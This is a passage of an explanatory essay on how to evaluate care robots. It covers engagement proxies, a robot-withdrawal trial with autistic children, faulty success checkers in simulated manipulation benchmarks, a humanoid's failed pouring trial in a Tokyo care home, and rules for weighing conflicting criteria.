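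Motivation was the most common measure, and seven of the 20 studies assessed it with single questions. One was "How much more motivated are you to change a health behavior?", which presupposes that the person has become more motivated.

Most of the studies measured behaviour, but Xu and colleagues had excluded any that looked only at user experience or perceptions of the robot, so research on social robots as a whole probably measures behaviour less often. Behaviour during a session is also only a proxy for lasting change. Someone who does ten squats when a robot encourages him may not still be exercising months later.

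*Use of Socially Assistive Robots in Physiotherapy* (He, Farlie and Carreno-Medrano, 2025) found 13 studies with patients. Seven of them reported acceptance, satisfaction, motivation or opinions of the robot, but no clinical outcome and no measure of how well patients performed or functioned. Five of the seven gave patients five sessions or fewer, which is probably too little exercise to change anyone's condition. The other two gave stroke patients 15 sessions over five to seven weeks, long enough to make measuring arm or hand function worthwhile, but reported only the robot's technical problems and how patients responded to it.

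A trial by Blanchard and colleagues, also in this review, shows how acceptance can mislead. It randomly assigned 27 people with low back pain to do stretching exercises with or without a robot. He and colleagues report a positive trend in acceptance, but the robot did not make patients more likely to keep up their exercises.

### When can a proxy stand in for an outcome?

Suppose a care home wants its residents to talk with other people more and is choosing between two talking robots. (These figures are invented.) Without a robot, residents talk with people for 60 minutes a day. With robot X, they use the robot for 40 minutes and talk with people for 45. With robot Y, they use it for 15 minutes and talk with people for 70. Y meets the home's goal, but the home would pick X if it judged the robots by engagement, and residents would then talk with people less than they did without a robot.

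A simple explanation could be that X chats whenever a resident is free, including at tea, when she would otherwise talk to her neighbour. Y might end each session by suggesting that she show somebody a photograph.

A correlation between use and conversation would not protect the home from choosing the wrong robot. Suppose half of the residents are talkative and half are quiet:

| | Minutes with the robot | Minutes talking with people |
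|---|---|---|
| Robot X, talkative residents | 60 | 65 |
| Robot X, quiet residents | 20 | 25 |
| Robot Y, talkative residents | 25 | 80 |
| Robot Y, quiet residents | 5 | 60 |

With either robot, residents who use it more also talk more with people, because talkative residents talk more to both. A maker could truthfully report this correlation even though replacing Y with X would raise average use by 25 minutes and cut average conversation with people by 25 minutes.

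The statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter condition in 1989, for medical trials that use an early sign, such as a laboratory result, in place of a later outcome. The proxy has to be related to the outcome, and it has to capture the intervention's whole effect on it. If T is the outcome, S the proxy and Z the intervention a person receives, this second requirement is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

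Once we know someone's score on the proxy, knowing which robot she had should tell us nothing more about her outcome. Robots X and Y fail this test. A resident who uses X for 20 minutes a day talks with people for 25 minutes, while a straight line through the two groups with Y gives 75 minutes of conversation for the same amount of use. Measuring use therefore leaves out most of the robots' effect on human contact.

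Some proxies track the outcome much more closely. If a robot reminds a man to take his blood-pressure tablets, it probably affects his blood pressure almost entirely through the tablets he swallows, so the number he swallows would be a good proxy. The number dispensed would be a worse one, since he may not take them, and his rating of the robot's voice would be worse still.

Evaluators need to measure the real outcome in at least some trials to establish that a proxy meets Prentice's condition. Even then the check is imperfect, because people choose how much to use a robot, and heavy users may differ from light users in other ways. A proxy that worked for one robot may also fail for the next, particularly if designers have trained the new robot to raise the proxy.

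### Taking the robot away

Many robots for autistic children are supposed to help them practise skills for later use with people. A child may learn to answer a robot's questions about feelings and still not know what to do when his sister cries. Testing him with the robot present cannot show whether he can use the skill without it, since he may be relying on its prompts. Researchers can remove the robot and observe how he behaves with people.

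Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, tried this with 40 autistic children aged five to nine. The children already had Qrobot, a penguin-shaped Chinese desktop robot that talks, tells stories and runs quizzes, and had used it for up to three months. After a first round of measurements, the researchers randomly assigned 20 families to keep using the robot as usual and 20 to put it out of sight and reach for eight weeks. They measured the children again after four and eight weeks, and interviewed their guardians both times. At the end, they had usable data for 19 children who had kept the robot and 18 who had not.

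The table's last column gives the model's estimate of how much the change over eight weeks differed between the groups, with its 95% confidence interval. A negative number means the score rose less, or fell more, among children who kept the robot.

| Measure (who answered) | Robot kept: start → end | Robot removed: start → end | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social motivation (guardian) | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 | −13.4 (−15.6 to −11.2) |
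| Reading emotions from pictures of eyes (child) | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 | −3.9 (−4.7 to −3.1) |
| Empathy (guardian) | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 | −8.5 (−9.7 to −7.3) |
| Anxiety (guardian; lower is better) | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 | −6.5 (−8.5 to −4.6) |
| Anxiety and depression (child; lower is better) | 64.0 → 40.2 | 69.2 → 68.8 | −25.2 (−34.2 to −16.2) |

Children who kept the robot became less anxious, but those who lost it did better on every measure concerned with other people. The children who kept the robot rated its usability 98 out of 100 on average, and an evaluator who saw only that score would have called the robot a success.

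The interviews were consistent with the quantitative results. One mother whose family had put the robot away said her child covered her with a blanket and told her to rest. A boy who had kept the robot answered its questions about emotions correctly, his guardian said, but often seemed confused or indifferent when his younger sister cried.

However, the guardians knew whether the robot was still there, and those who had put it away may have looked harder for signs of progress. The picture test is less open to this bias because the children answered it themselves, but looking at photographs of eyes is quite different from comforting a sister. The children who lost the robot had also been diagnosed longer ago, an average of 21 months compared with 15. Adjusting for this and for age hardly changed the results.

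Parents may also have done more with their children after the robot was withdrawn. Eleven of the 18 guardians in the withdrawal group reported more shared activities, such as reading or playing outdoors, and nine reported more tablet or television time. If reading together produced the gains, the main problem with the robot was that it took up time parents might otherwise have spent with their children. Meng and colleagues did not record how long anyone used the robot or how families divided their time, so they treat this displacement as a hypothesis.

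The difference in social motivation is about twice the standard deviation of the children's starting scores, and more than four times the pooled effect on social and communication skills in Kim and Jeon's review, which also covered autistic children. It would be surprising if putting a small robot away for eight weeks had so large an effect. The anxiety results are also odd. If the robot had been keeping the children calm, removing it should have made them more anxious, but their scores barely changed, while scores improved among the children who kept the robot. Perhaps the calming effect builds up over many months, but another team should repeat the trial before anyone uses it to advise parents.

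The trial also lacked a group that had never had the robot. Children may have improved after losing it because they began using something they had learned from it with people, or because it had been holding them back. This third group could help separate these explanations. So could returning the robot and measuring the children again, but the last measurements came before families could have it back.

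Checking whether benefits last after a robot is removed is a fair test of a robot meant to teach, but not of one meant to comfort. The lack of lasting benefit in the Australian trial of Paro, a robot seal, would count against a claim that Paro changes residents permanently, but not against a claim that it comforts them while they have it.

### New robots and familiar ones

People often show extra interest in something because it is new. This novelty effect can make a robot look better in its first week than it will in its tenth. In the Australian trial, residents at first showed more pleasure with Paro than with the plush toy, but the gap shrank over time, perhaps because Paro became less novel.

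Many studies end before novelty can wear off. Of the 38 laboratory and field studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 25 involved a single interaction. In public places, novelty may also affect who takes part. *A Case Study on the Acceptance of a Humanoid Robotic Head* therefore asked visitors whether they had come specifically to see the robot.

Longer trials help only if researchers report results over time. An eight-week average of 20 minutes' use a day could come from steady use, or from an hour a day at first and almost none by the end. In an attention-matched comparison, the comparison activity should also be as new to participants as the robot.

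The children in the Qrobot trial already knew the robot, so novelty influenced the results less. But families who had tried the robot and given up on it were unlikely to join, so the sample probably favoured families that it suited. Novelty can also make early ratings too low, because an unfamiliar robot can frighten or confuse people at first.

### When carers answer for someone else

Some people with dementia cannot follow a questionnaire, and young children may not be able to either. In the Qrobot trial, researchers read the questions aloud to 28 of the 40 children, including every five- and six-year-old. Meng and colleagues therefore relied mainly on guardians to assess anxiety. Several of the physiotherapy studies also asked parents, relatives or staff what they thought.

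A carer's answers are most useful for things she can see, such as whether a resident paces, eats her lunch or sleeps through the night. They are less useful for loneliness, because someone can sit quietly among others and still feel lonely. A carer may also rate the robot's effect on her own day without meaning to. If the robot seal gives the carer a quiet half-hour, she may overestimate how contented the resident is.

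One person's answers to several questionnaires can share the same bias. The guardians in the Qrobot trial rated social motivation, empathy and anxiety, so a hopeful parent might have given favourable answers on all three. Agreement between these scores is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a guardian and an independent observer.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by having observers code video that doesn't show the robot, without telling them which residents have had it. They can also question residents who are still able to answer, and compare their answers with their carers'. If the two disagree about the residents' loneliness, there is little reason to trust carers' ratings of residents who can't answer. If evaluators ask carers whether they themselves would like to keep the robot, they should report the answers as the carers' acceptance, not the residents'.

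### When engagement is the goal, or a condition of reaching it

Sometimes engagement is a care home's goal. A resident who would otherwise stare at the wall may be better off stroking a robot seal, even if her agitation score and her memory stay the same. Engagement was accordingly one of the primary outcomes in the Australian trial. A hedonist would add that an enjoyable quarter of an hour needs no further justification. This defence holds when enjoyment or absorption is the stated aim and the robot does not take time from something the resident would value more. It supports measuring her pleasure more than the time she spends with the robot, since people also spend a long time with machines that bore them or that they cannot get to work.

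Some other benefits also depend on engagement. Meng and colleagues accept that no intervention with children works unless the children take part, and He and colleagues note that time spent in rehabilitation is part of its dose. If a patient ignores a robot that leads stretching exercises, the exercises cannot loosen his back. Low engagement can therefore rule out such a benefit. But he may enjoy the robot's jokes and do the exercises badly, so high engagement is not enough to establish one.

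Some benefits of robots and sensors don't depend on engagement. The sleep sensors under mattresses in Japanese care homes are useful partly because residents can forget they are there, and a person being moved from a bed to a stretcher may want the transfer to be over. For devices like these, more interaction time could be a sign that something has gone wrong.

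## Does a recorded success mean the robot did the task?

Researchers usually judge a robot that fetches water or presses a button by its success rate, the share of attempts that count as successes. Somebody has to decide which attempts count, even though the rate looks more objective than a questionnaire. In large tests, a computer applies a written rule to every attempt, and the rule can be wrong.

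### From an instruction to a ranking

A manipulation benchmark is a standard set of object-handling tasks. Many benchmarks run in simulation because tests on physical robots are expensive and hard for other laboratories to reproduce.

The designers start with an instruction, such as placing an object on a stand. They then write a success checker, a rule that labels each attempt a success or a failure. The rule sets conditions on quantities available from the simulator, such as the positions of the object and the stand and the last command sent to each gripper (the robot's hand). In RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, the object has to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally, and the last command to both grippers has to be "open".

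The simulator tests the conditions repeatedly while the robot moves. The attempt ends as a success the first time they all hold, or as a failure if time runs out. If c(x) is 1 when a state x of the simulated scene meets the conditions and 0 when it does not, the label for attempt i is

yᵢ = the largest value of c(x) during the attempt

and the success rate over N attempts is

(y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

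The designers then combine the rates for different tasks and rank the policies. *MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the rates within each of six task families and gives every family equal weight. A simple average over all attempts would give more weight to families with more tasks, and could rank the policies differently.

Designers can test a checker with a scripted expert, a program written to do the task correctly. RoboTwin 2.0 keeps a starting layout only if the expert passes. This confirms that the checker accepts one correct way to do the task. But a learned policy may stop halfway or find another way to finish, and the expert's attempts do not show how the checker would label those cases.

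### How SimAudit finds faulty checkers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, looked for errors in those untested cases. In a phantom success, the checker credits an attempt that does not fulfil the instruction. In a silent failure, it rejects an attempt that does. Their system, SimAudit, uses a language model to search for both in four stages:

1. The model writes down what the instruction requires, without using the checker's code. It then writes down, from the code alone, what the checker accepts.
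2. It proposes up to four situations in which the two would disagree.
3. It creates each situation in the unmodified simulator, where possible by moving the robot as a policy would, and runs the original checker.
4. A second model looks at pictures of the scene from several angles and judges whether the robot has fulfilled the instruction. It knows the checker's verdict but never sees the code.

In the stand task, the checker tested neither the object's height nor whether it touched the stand. The first model found this flaw, made the robot hold a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand, and then commanded the gripper to open. The checker recorded a success at the next simulation step, while the fingers were still closed around the mouse.

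Song and colleagues audited 142 tasks from three benchmarks. The model proposed 568 situations, and in 183 of them the checker gave the verdict the model had predicted. The second model rejected about two-thirds of those 183. On RoboTwin 2.0, the most common reason for rejection was that the situation could arise only by teleporting an object. After the researchers removed duplicates, 61 defects remained, in 49 tasks. Forty of these defects led the checker to credit incomplete work, and 21 led it to reject valid work.

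Two people independently confirmed all 61 defects. They also examined 50 of the rejected cases and found no real defects. These checks are good evidence that the reported defects are real, but they cannot reveal defects the model never proposed, so the true number may be higher.

| Cause | Defects | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | The robot lifts a bottle 3 cm and passes a task that requires shaking it | Credits incomplete work |
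| Proxy signal | 16 | The checker reads the command to open the gripper, although the fingers still hold the mouse | Ten credit incomplete work, six reject valid work |
| Unstated requirement | 15 | The robot picks up one bottle with each arm, as instructed, but fails because the bottles are not at the centre of the table | Rejects valid work |
| Loose geometry | 10 | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as being inside it | Credits incomplete work |
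| Transient success | 3 | A stack of three blocks counts as finished, although it is falling within 60 milliseconds | Credits incomplete work |

The three benchmarks differ in which scoring error is more common. In RoboCasa365, a set of kitchen tasks, 17 of the 18 defects caused incomplete work to be counted as a success. In RoboDojo, nine of the 12 defects caused valid work to be counted as a failure. RoboTwin 2.0 had 20 defects that led to false successes and 11 that led to false failures. Simulated success rates are therefore not always too high, and subtracting a few points from them is not a reliable correction.

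Some of the 61 defects are less serious than others. In ten of them, all on RoboTwin 2.0, the checker recorded a success while the gripper still held the object. When Song and colleagues let the simulation continue, the object ended up in the right place all ten times. But the benchmark ends the attempt before the robot releases the object, so it records the same success for a policy that would go on to release it as for one that would stop and leave the task unfinished.

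Whether a requirement is "unstated" can also depend on how one reads the instruction. RoboDojo's checker was plainly wrong to reject the digit 8 after a half turn, since the turn makes no visible difference. It is less obvious that a robot told to put a stapler on a mat may leave it crooked. Song and colleagues treat whatever the instruction leaves out as permitted. That is a sensible rule for an audit, but a person asked to lay a table knows to line up the forks without being told.

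### Scoring the same attempts again

Song and colleagues repaired the checkers. The new versions measure whether the fingers are pressing on an object, add missing conditions, remove unstated ones and require a success to last for one second. The repaired checkers accepted 1,233 attempts by the scripted experts, which suggests that the repairs did not make the tasks harder than the designers intended.

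The researchers then used both the original and the repaired checkers to score the same attempts by published policies. The table gives some of the results.

| Benchmark and policy | Original success rate | Repaired success rate | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0: LingBot-VA | 93.1% | 90.0% | 3.1% |
| RoboTwin 2.0: X-VLA | 64.9% | 61.6% | 4.7% |
| RoboTwin 2.0: π0.5 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 5.6% |
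| RoboCasa365: GR00T N1.5, all training data | 41.2% | 38.8% | 2.4% |
| RoboCasa365: Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 38.2% | 34.8% | 6.1% |
| RoboDojo: Rex-M1 | 35.5% | 40.0% | 4.5% |
| RoboDojo: VPP | 30.0% | 39.1% | 9.1% |

The largest change was for VPP, and every changed verdict was in its favour. But on RoboDojo and RoboCasa365, Song and colleagues rescored only tasks in which they had already found a defect, so the effect on the full benchmarks would probably be smaller. On RoboTwin 2.0 they rescored all 50 tasks, which changed 3.1% to 5.6% of each policy's verdicts.

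Scores on individual tasks sometimes changed far more. In a bell-pressing task, the simulator registered contact across an air gap of up to 2 cm, so the original checker counted some attempts as successes even though the gripper had stopped above the bell. With the repaired checker, X-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 20%. π0.5 lost all its successes, while LingBot-VA kept all of its. In the stapler task, the correction raised Evo-1's score. Evo-1 had no recorded successes because the original checker required a precise angle, but it succeeded in most attempts once Song and colleagues removed that requirement.

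Averaging hides these changes. If all 50 tasks count equally, a fall of 75 points on one of them lowers the overall rate by only

75 / 50 = 1.5 points

A laboratory that reads only the overall score would hardly notice that X-VLA usually fails to touch the bell.

### By what margin, and for how long?

Even a good checker gives only a yes-or-no result. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating requirements about quantities that change over time, also measures how close a robot came to meeting each requirement.

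Consider a simulated task from LIBERO, another benchmark, in which the robot puts two mugs on two plates. Among other conditions, the centre of each mug has to be less than 30 mm from the centre of its plate, measured horizontally. If d is that distance in millimetres for one mug, the requirement that the mug stays close enough for a full second is

G[0, 1 s] (30 − d ≥ 0)

G means "at every moment in the window", and the window here runs from one second ago until now. The robustness score at time t is the smallest margin in that window:

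ρ(t) = min (30 − d(t′)), for all t′ from t − 1 s to t

If the mug's greatest distance from the plate's centre was 26 mm, the score is +4 mm. If the distance peaked at 33 mm, even briefly, the score is −3 mm. The score is positive if the robot met the requirement and negative if it did not, and its size is the margin.

*SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents a tool that calculates such scores during simulated attempts. On the mug task, the original checker recorded 50 successes in 50 attempts for the policy VLA-Adapter and 45 for π0.5. All five of π0.5's failures were within 4 mm of the threshold, and when the researchers looked at the images, they found both mugs resting on their plates in all five attempts. Counting these as successes raises π0.5's score to 50 out of 50, the same as VLA-Adapter's.

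That difference was weak evidence to begin with. If two equally good policies made 50 attempts each and had five failures between them, all five would belong to the same policy by chance about one time in 18.

Another task, putting a chocolate pudding in a basket, shows why the margin is useful. In two attempts the pudding ended up just inside the basket, but one succeeded by 0.056 mm and the other failed by 14.9 mm. A third attempt failed by 448.5 mm because the robot had put a juice carton in the basket instead. The success rate does not distinguish between these two failures.

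Mensah and Kress-Gazit also tested whether successes lasted. In 47 successful attempts at the mug task by another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, they let the policy continue for one second after the checker recorded a success. The goal remained satisfied for the whole second in only 16 attempts. In one of the others, the mug touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted the mug 26.5 mm.

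The other 31 recorded successes are poor evidence that the robot would have left both mugs on their plates. They were not necessarily failures, since a robot that lifts a mug again may be about to set it down properly, and one extra second is too short to tell.

### How hard did the robot press?

A policy can complete a task in an unacceptable way. Mensah and Kress-Gazit measured the contact force on the robot as it turned on a simulated stove and put a moka pot on it. They set a limit of 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14 kg object, following a technical specification for collaborative robots. OpenVLA-OFT exceeded the limit in 42 of its 49 successes, and π0.5 in 47 of its 50.

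Many of these violations were brief. The researchers therefore wrote a second rule, which allows a force above 140 N if it drops below that level within half a second and never reaches 280 N:

(f < 280) ∧ F[0, 0.5 s] (f < 140)

Here f is the force, ∧ means "and", and F means "at some moment in the window". OpenVLA-OFT broke this rule in 15 of its successes and π0.5 in 12. Subtracting the violations from the successes gives the following counts.

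| Policy | Successes in 50 attempts | Successes that met the 140 N limit | Successes that met the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 49 | 7 | 34 |
| π0.5 | 50 | 3 | 38 |

OpenVLA-OFT does better under the first rule and π0.5 under the second. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they show that the choice of force rule could decide which policy looks safer. The researchers wrote the second rule after seeing how the policies had violated the first. That is reasonable in an exploratory study, but it carries the same risk as choosing a trial's primary outcome late.

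The finger was pressing a stove button in every case, so the results do not show how hard either policy would press on a person. But they do show that a policy can succeed almost every time while using forces that would be worrying if the robot were holding somebody's hand, so a care home would have to test the force separately.

### Partial credit

Partial-credit scoring gives points for completing part of a task, which separates a robot that almost finished from one that never started. In *RoboEval*, Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025) divide each task into stages and record which ones the robot completes. Three of the policies they tested never succeeded in lifting a tray, but each completed, on average, between 35% and 48% of the stages.

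The points still depend on what the designers chose to reward. In RoboDojo's bowl-stacking task, a robot scores 100 if it stacks three bowls properly and returns its arms to their starting position, 15 if it stacks any two bowls upright and opens its gripper, and 0 otherwise. Mensah and Kress-Gazit tested π0.5 on 25 layouts. It succeeded on 19, and each of the six failures scored 15, so its average score was

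(19 × 100 + 6 × 15) / 25 = 79.6

In one of those six failures, the robot stacked all the bowls but did not move its arms back. In another, it moved its arms back but the bowls had tipped over. Someone who wanted the bowls put away would much prefer the first result, but someone who had to reach past the robot's arms might worry more about the first. Reporting each requirement separately, as SPECOLA can, lets readers decide which failure matters more to them.

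### Right object, wrong reason

A robot may also complete a task without following the instruction. Suppose a resident asks for water, and the robot brings the glass on the left because it always takes whatever is on the left. If the water happens to be there, the checker correctly records that the resident received water. But this success is poor evidence that the robot would bring her juice if she asked for it.

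Li and colleagues tested whether a simulated robot followed instructions by starting it from exactly the same scene several times and naming a different object each time. A robot that always picks the same object fails as soon as the instruction names another. Across ten policies and 1,000 starting scenes, the robot chose correctly under every instruction in only 3.9% of scenes. Choosing at random would have succeeded in 16%. An agent based on the language model GPT-6 succeeded in 88%, so the instructions were clear enough to follow.

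The policies were often able to pick up the objects but chose the wrong one. This also happened in tasks they had trained on, so unfamiliar scenes cannot fully explain it. Two policies trained on the same data did follow instructions about colour, so the problem is not inevitable. A care robot has to respond to different residents' requests, so a test that changes the request and nothing else would be more informative than a hundred successful repeats of one request.

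### Ranking policies and judging fitness for care

Success rates can still be useful for comparing policies despite these errors. Song and colleagues' repairs changed nearly every policy's score but left the ranking of policies unchanged on all three benchmarks. If a faulty checker adds or removes about the same number of successes for every policy, the ranking stays the same.

On RoboDojo, however, repairing the checker cut the gap between the two leading policies from 5.5 percentage points to 0.9. Each policy made 110 attempts, and after the repair Rex-M1 had 44 successes and VPP had 43. With so few attempts, a success rate near 40% has a margin of error of about nine points in either direction. Rex-M1 stayed ahead, but neither the original nor the repaired checker gives good evidence that it is better than VPP.

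*RoboEval* provides another argument for success rates. Wang and colleagues tested six policy versions on eight simulated two-armed tasks and recorded success, progress through the stages and measures such as collisions, distance travelled and smoothness. To compare how well each measure separated the policies, they divided the standard deviation of the policies' scores by their average (the coefficient of variation). Success rate had the highest coefficient, at least 1.0 in every condition.

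That value is high partly because the policies seldom succeeded, and dividing by a small average gives a large result. In the tray task, the six success rates were 32%, 26%, 14% and three zeros, which gives a coefficient above 1. If every policy had succeeded 60 percentage points more often, the gaps between them would have been the same, but the coefficient would have fallen to about 0.2. A measure can also separate policies well for the wrong reason. The original bell checker separated X-VLA from policies that stopped further from the bell, although X-VLA usually did not touch the bell either.

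A policy's success rate is also a poor guide to the other qualities that Wang and colleagues measured. The policy with the highest success rate on a task had the best score in only 34 of 104 comparisons on other measures. When packing a box, π0.5 succeeded in 54% of attempts and ACT, a smaller policy trained for that one task, in 48%, a difference well within the margin of error. But the robot's grippers travelled 4.6 m under π0.5 and 1.7 m under ACT, and π0.5's movements were about four times as jerky. In a block-stacking task, GR00T succeeded in 4% of attempts and another policy in 6%, but the robot's arms and body collided with each other 23.6 times per attempt under GR00T and 2.0 times under the other policy.

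The other measures need interpretation too. A robot that moves more smoothly, for example, may be no better at the task. Robots moved more smoothly than the human operators in 26 of 48 comparisons, but the humans were faster and dropped fewer things. Wang and colleagues think the robots were smoother because people make small corrections when steering a robot remotely.

A laboratory deciding which of several policies to develop further can reasonably start with success rate, provided that the gaps are large and no fault in the checkers favours one policy. A care home, however, needs to know whether a robot is good enough for particular jobs, and even the best of six policies may not be. Even after the repairs, the leading policy on RoboDojo failed 60% of the attempts that Song and colleagues rescored.

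Suppose a home would accept a robot that could press a resident's call button at least nine times out of ten, and suppose the simulated bell task were a fair test of that. X-VLA would pass with its original score of 95% but fail with its corrected score of 20%, even though it ranked fourth overall among the five policies on RoboTwin 2.0 both before and after the correction.

### Do physical tests have the same problems?

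Testing a physical robot removes some sources of error, because an observer can hear whether a bell rings and see whether a stack of bowls falls over. But physical tests lack the exact record of positions and forces that a simulator provides. Mensah and Kress-Gazit point out that data from real sensors arrives at different times and with different delays, and that the software may interpret the scene incorrectly. They plan to extend their tool to physical robots.

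A person or a program also has to decide whether each physical attempt succeeded. AutoEval, a system for testing policies on real robots, uses trained models for this. Song and colleagues cite FailBench, a benchmark that tests how reliably models that interpret images and text can tell whether an attempt succeeded. The best model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the model identifies correctly.

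If such a judge were right about 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and the true success rate were p, the recorded rate would be

0.77p + 0.23(1 − p) = 0.23 + 0.54p

A robot that truly succeeded 20% of the time would score about 34%, and one that succeeded 90% of the time would score about 72%. With enough attempts, the judge would still rank the better robot first, but it would overstate the worse robot's success rate and understate the better one's. In the repaired simulations, too, the order was more trustworthy than the scores.

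Human judges may see more, but they also need a rule for what counts as success. The startup that claims a 99.5% success rate for its towel-folding robot has to decide how neat a folded towel must be. Even with a clear rule, readers cannot work out the success rate if the testers, like AIREC's developers, do not publish their counts.

Direct evidence is scarcer for physical tests than for simulation. Neither SimAudit nor SPECOLA tested a physical robot. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, by Jiang and colleagues, examined whether policies can use shortcuts and whether differences between policies are statistically significant, but Song and colleagues list it among audits of simulated benchmarks. It gives reason for caution about simulated rankings but doesn't show how often people mislabel attempts by physical robots.

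### The D1 in a Tokyo care home

A recent trial in Japan shows what a physical test can reveal and what reports of it can leave out. The Japanese AI company ZEALS makes the D1, a wheeled humanoid 129 cm tall. Infobae's *Japón planea operar 10 millones de robots con IA en 2040* (2026) reports that it sells from 5 million yen (about $32,000) and that each arm can lift up to 5 kg. ZEALS intends it to guide people, carry things and help serve meals in hospitals, care homes, factories and hotels, according to スミーレ's *準国産ヒューマノイド「D1」登場 “あのロボット”と同じ129.3cmのコンパクトボディ* (2026).

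The care home Hospitalment Bunkyo Sendagi tried ZEALS's humanoid robot, the D1. According to HK01's *日本試用ZEALS人形機械人D1！倒水手震頻繁 專家：距離實用仍遠*, the robot recognised spoken instructions and delivered objects. When it then lifted a glass jug to pour liquid, its arm shook, the jug wobbled, liquid spilled, and several attempts failed. The robot also responded slowly and was inconsistent when it repeated an action. Technicians at the trial acknowledged that it was still far from practical use.

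凤凰网's *倒水手抖、拎不起水壶！日本护理机器人首测翻车* (2026) gives much the same account. According to its headline, the robot could not lift the jug, but the article describes an unsteady lift followed by shaky pouring. A jug of water normally weighs well under 5 kg, so the robot probably lacked control rather than strength.

Both accounts are second-hand. HK01 republished a Chinese technology site's article, and 凤凰网 cites only unnamed reports. They agree that the pouring went badly, but this may be because they drew on the same original. Neither gives the number of attempts or what counted as a successful pour, so there is no success rate to compare with a carer's or another robot's.

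By any plausible rule, the repeated spills still show that this robot, as tested, could not reliably pour drinks for residents. The successful deliveries are harder to interpret. The robot may have handed the right object to the right person without help, or a technician may have placed the object in its gripper and cleared a path. Those two successes would mean very different things for a home that is short of staff.

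The word "successful" can also describe the trial instead of the robot. In March 2026, ZEALS (2026) announced that it had "successfully conducted" a three-day demonstration with a different humanoid, the Unitree G1, at the University of Tsukuba Hospital. That could mean that the robot did its tasks or that the demonstration went ahead as planned. When a hospital in Nagoya tested the D1 in late August by having it guide visitors and clear canteen tables, ZEALS's chief executive, Masahiro Shimizu, said it was important both to collect training data and to make sure the robot was useful in practice. A trial in which the robot spilled a jug of water could still meet the first aim, because the failure could provide training data.

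## What happens when the criteria conflict?

The robot that calms residents best may also take up the most staff time, which would force a choice between efficient care and people's wellbeing. Supporters of assistive devices often argue that the same device improves both. *Increasing efficiency and well-being* calls this the double-benefit argument. If it is true of a robot, nobody has to choose between the two.

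Suppose a care home is choosing between three robots. It has already settled whose goals count, and its evaluators have scored each robot from 0 to 100 on three criteria. (All the figures are invented.)

| Robot | Distress relieved | Staff time freed | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 85 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 |

To choose one, the home needs a rule for combining the scores, and any such rule involves an assumption about how far a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another.

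### Five rules

The most familiar rule is the weighted sum. Evaluators multiply each score by a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and add the results. With weights of 0.6 for distress, 0.2 for staff time and 0.2 for safety, robot A scores

0.6 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 66

C scores 60 and B 53. If the home swaps the weights for distress and staff time, B leads with 71, C stays at 60 and A falls to 46. Under the first set of weights, one point of distress relief is worth three points of staff time, however little staff time the robot frees. High scores on some criteria can also make up for even the lowest score on another. A robot that scored 100 on distress relief and staff time but 0 on safety would total 80 under either set of weights, more than any of the three.

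To prevent that, the home could set a required minimum for each criterion. If the minimum is 50, only C passes. If it is 35, B and C both pass, and the home needs another rule to choose between them. If the home requires 70 for safety, it buys none of the robots. A minimum implies that no other benefit can compensate for falling below it. With a minimum of 50, a score of 49 rules a robot out even though 50 would be acceptable.

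Judging each robot by its worst score puts C first with 60, ahead of B with 40 and A with 30. This makes sense if one serious weakness would make a robot useless. But it ignores every score except the worst, so C would also beat a robot that scored 59 for safety and 100 for everything else.

Under strict priority, the home ranks the criteria and uses a lower one only to break ties on those above it. If safety comes first, all three robots tie, and A wins if distress comes second, or B if staff time does. With this ranking, no reduction in distress can make up for even the smallest loss of safety, so A would have come last if it had scored 59 for safety. Measured scores seldom tie exactly, so the lower criteria would rarely affect the choice.

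Evaluators who do not want to trade one good for another can limit themselves to ruling out any robot that another robot equals or beats on every criterion and beats on at least one. A, B and C all pass this test. A fourth robot, D, with scores of 50, 20 and 60, would fail because A and C are both better at relieving distress and freeing time and just as safe. People with opposite priorities can agree to rule out D, but they still have to choose among the other three.

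A home can also combine rules, for example by setting a minimum for safety and using a weighted sum for the rest.

### For which weights does a ranking hold?

Equal weights are also a choice, though they may look neutral. Here they put B first with 61.7, followed by C with 60 and A with 56.7.

Evaluators can instead report every set of weights for which each robot wins. The three robots are equally safe, so the weight on safety cannot affect their order. Only the split between distress and staff time matters. If p is distress's share of the weight on those two criteria, the robots score

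A = 80p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 50p

B = 40p + 85(1 − p) = 85 − 45p

C = 60

B ranks first when p is below about 56%, C when p is between about 56% and 60%, and A when p is above 60%. A manager who thinks distress matters twice as much as staff time has a p of about 67%, so she can see that A suits her without accepting anyone else's weights.

C's narrow lead also depends on its exact scores. If it scored 58 instead of 60 for distress and staff time, no weights would put it first, although it would still win under the worst-score rule. Evaluators should therefore test different scores, within their margins of error, as well as different weights.

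One way to obtain weights is to ask people to choose between imaginary robots. *The value of social robots supporting informal care* describes such an experiment with 400 informal caregivers in Hungary and 400 in Poland. The robots differed in appearance, size, function, remote monitoring, emergency calls and monthly cost. From people's choices, researchers can estimate how much a feature makes a robot more attractive (β_feature) and how much each extra unit of cost makes it less so (β_cost). The feature is then worth

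−β_feature / β_cost

in money. The caregivers most valued robots that help with everyday tasks. The people they look after might have chosen differently.

An average weight can also hide strong disagreement. In *Economic evaluation*, Duclos and Amirabdollahian (2014) asked experts to rate possible functions of ACCOMPANY, a European robot for older people living at home. One expert gave "empathy and emotion" 5 out of 5 for necessity and another gave it 1, so their average of 3 represents neither view.

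### When a change of scale changes the winner

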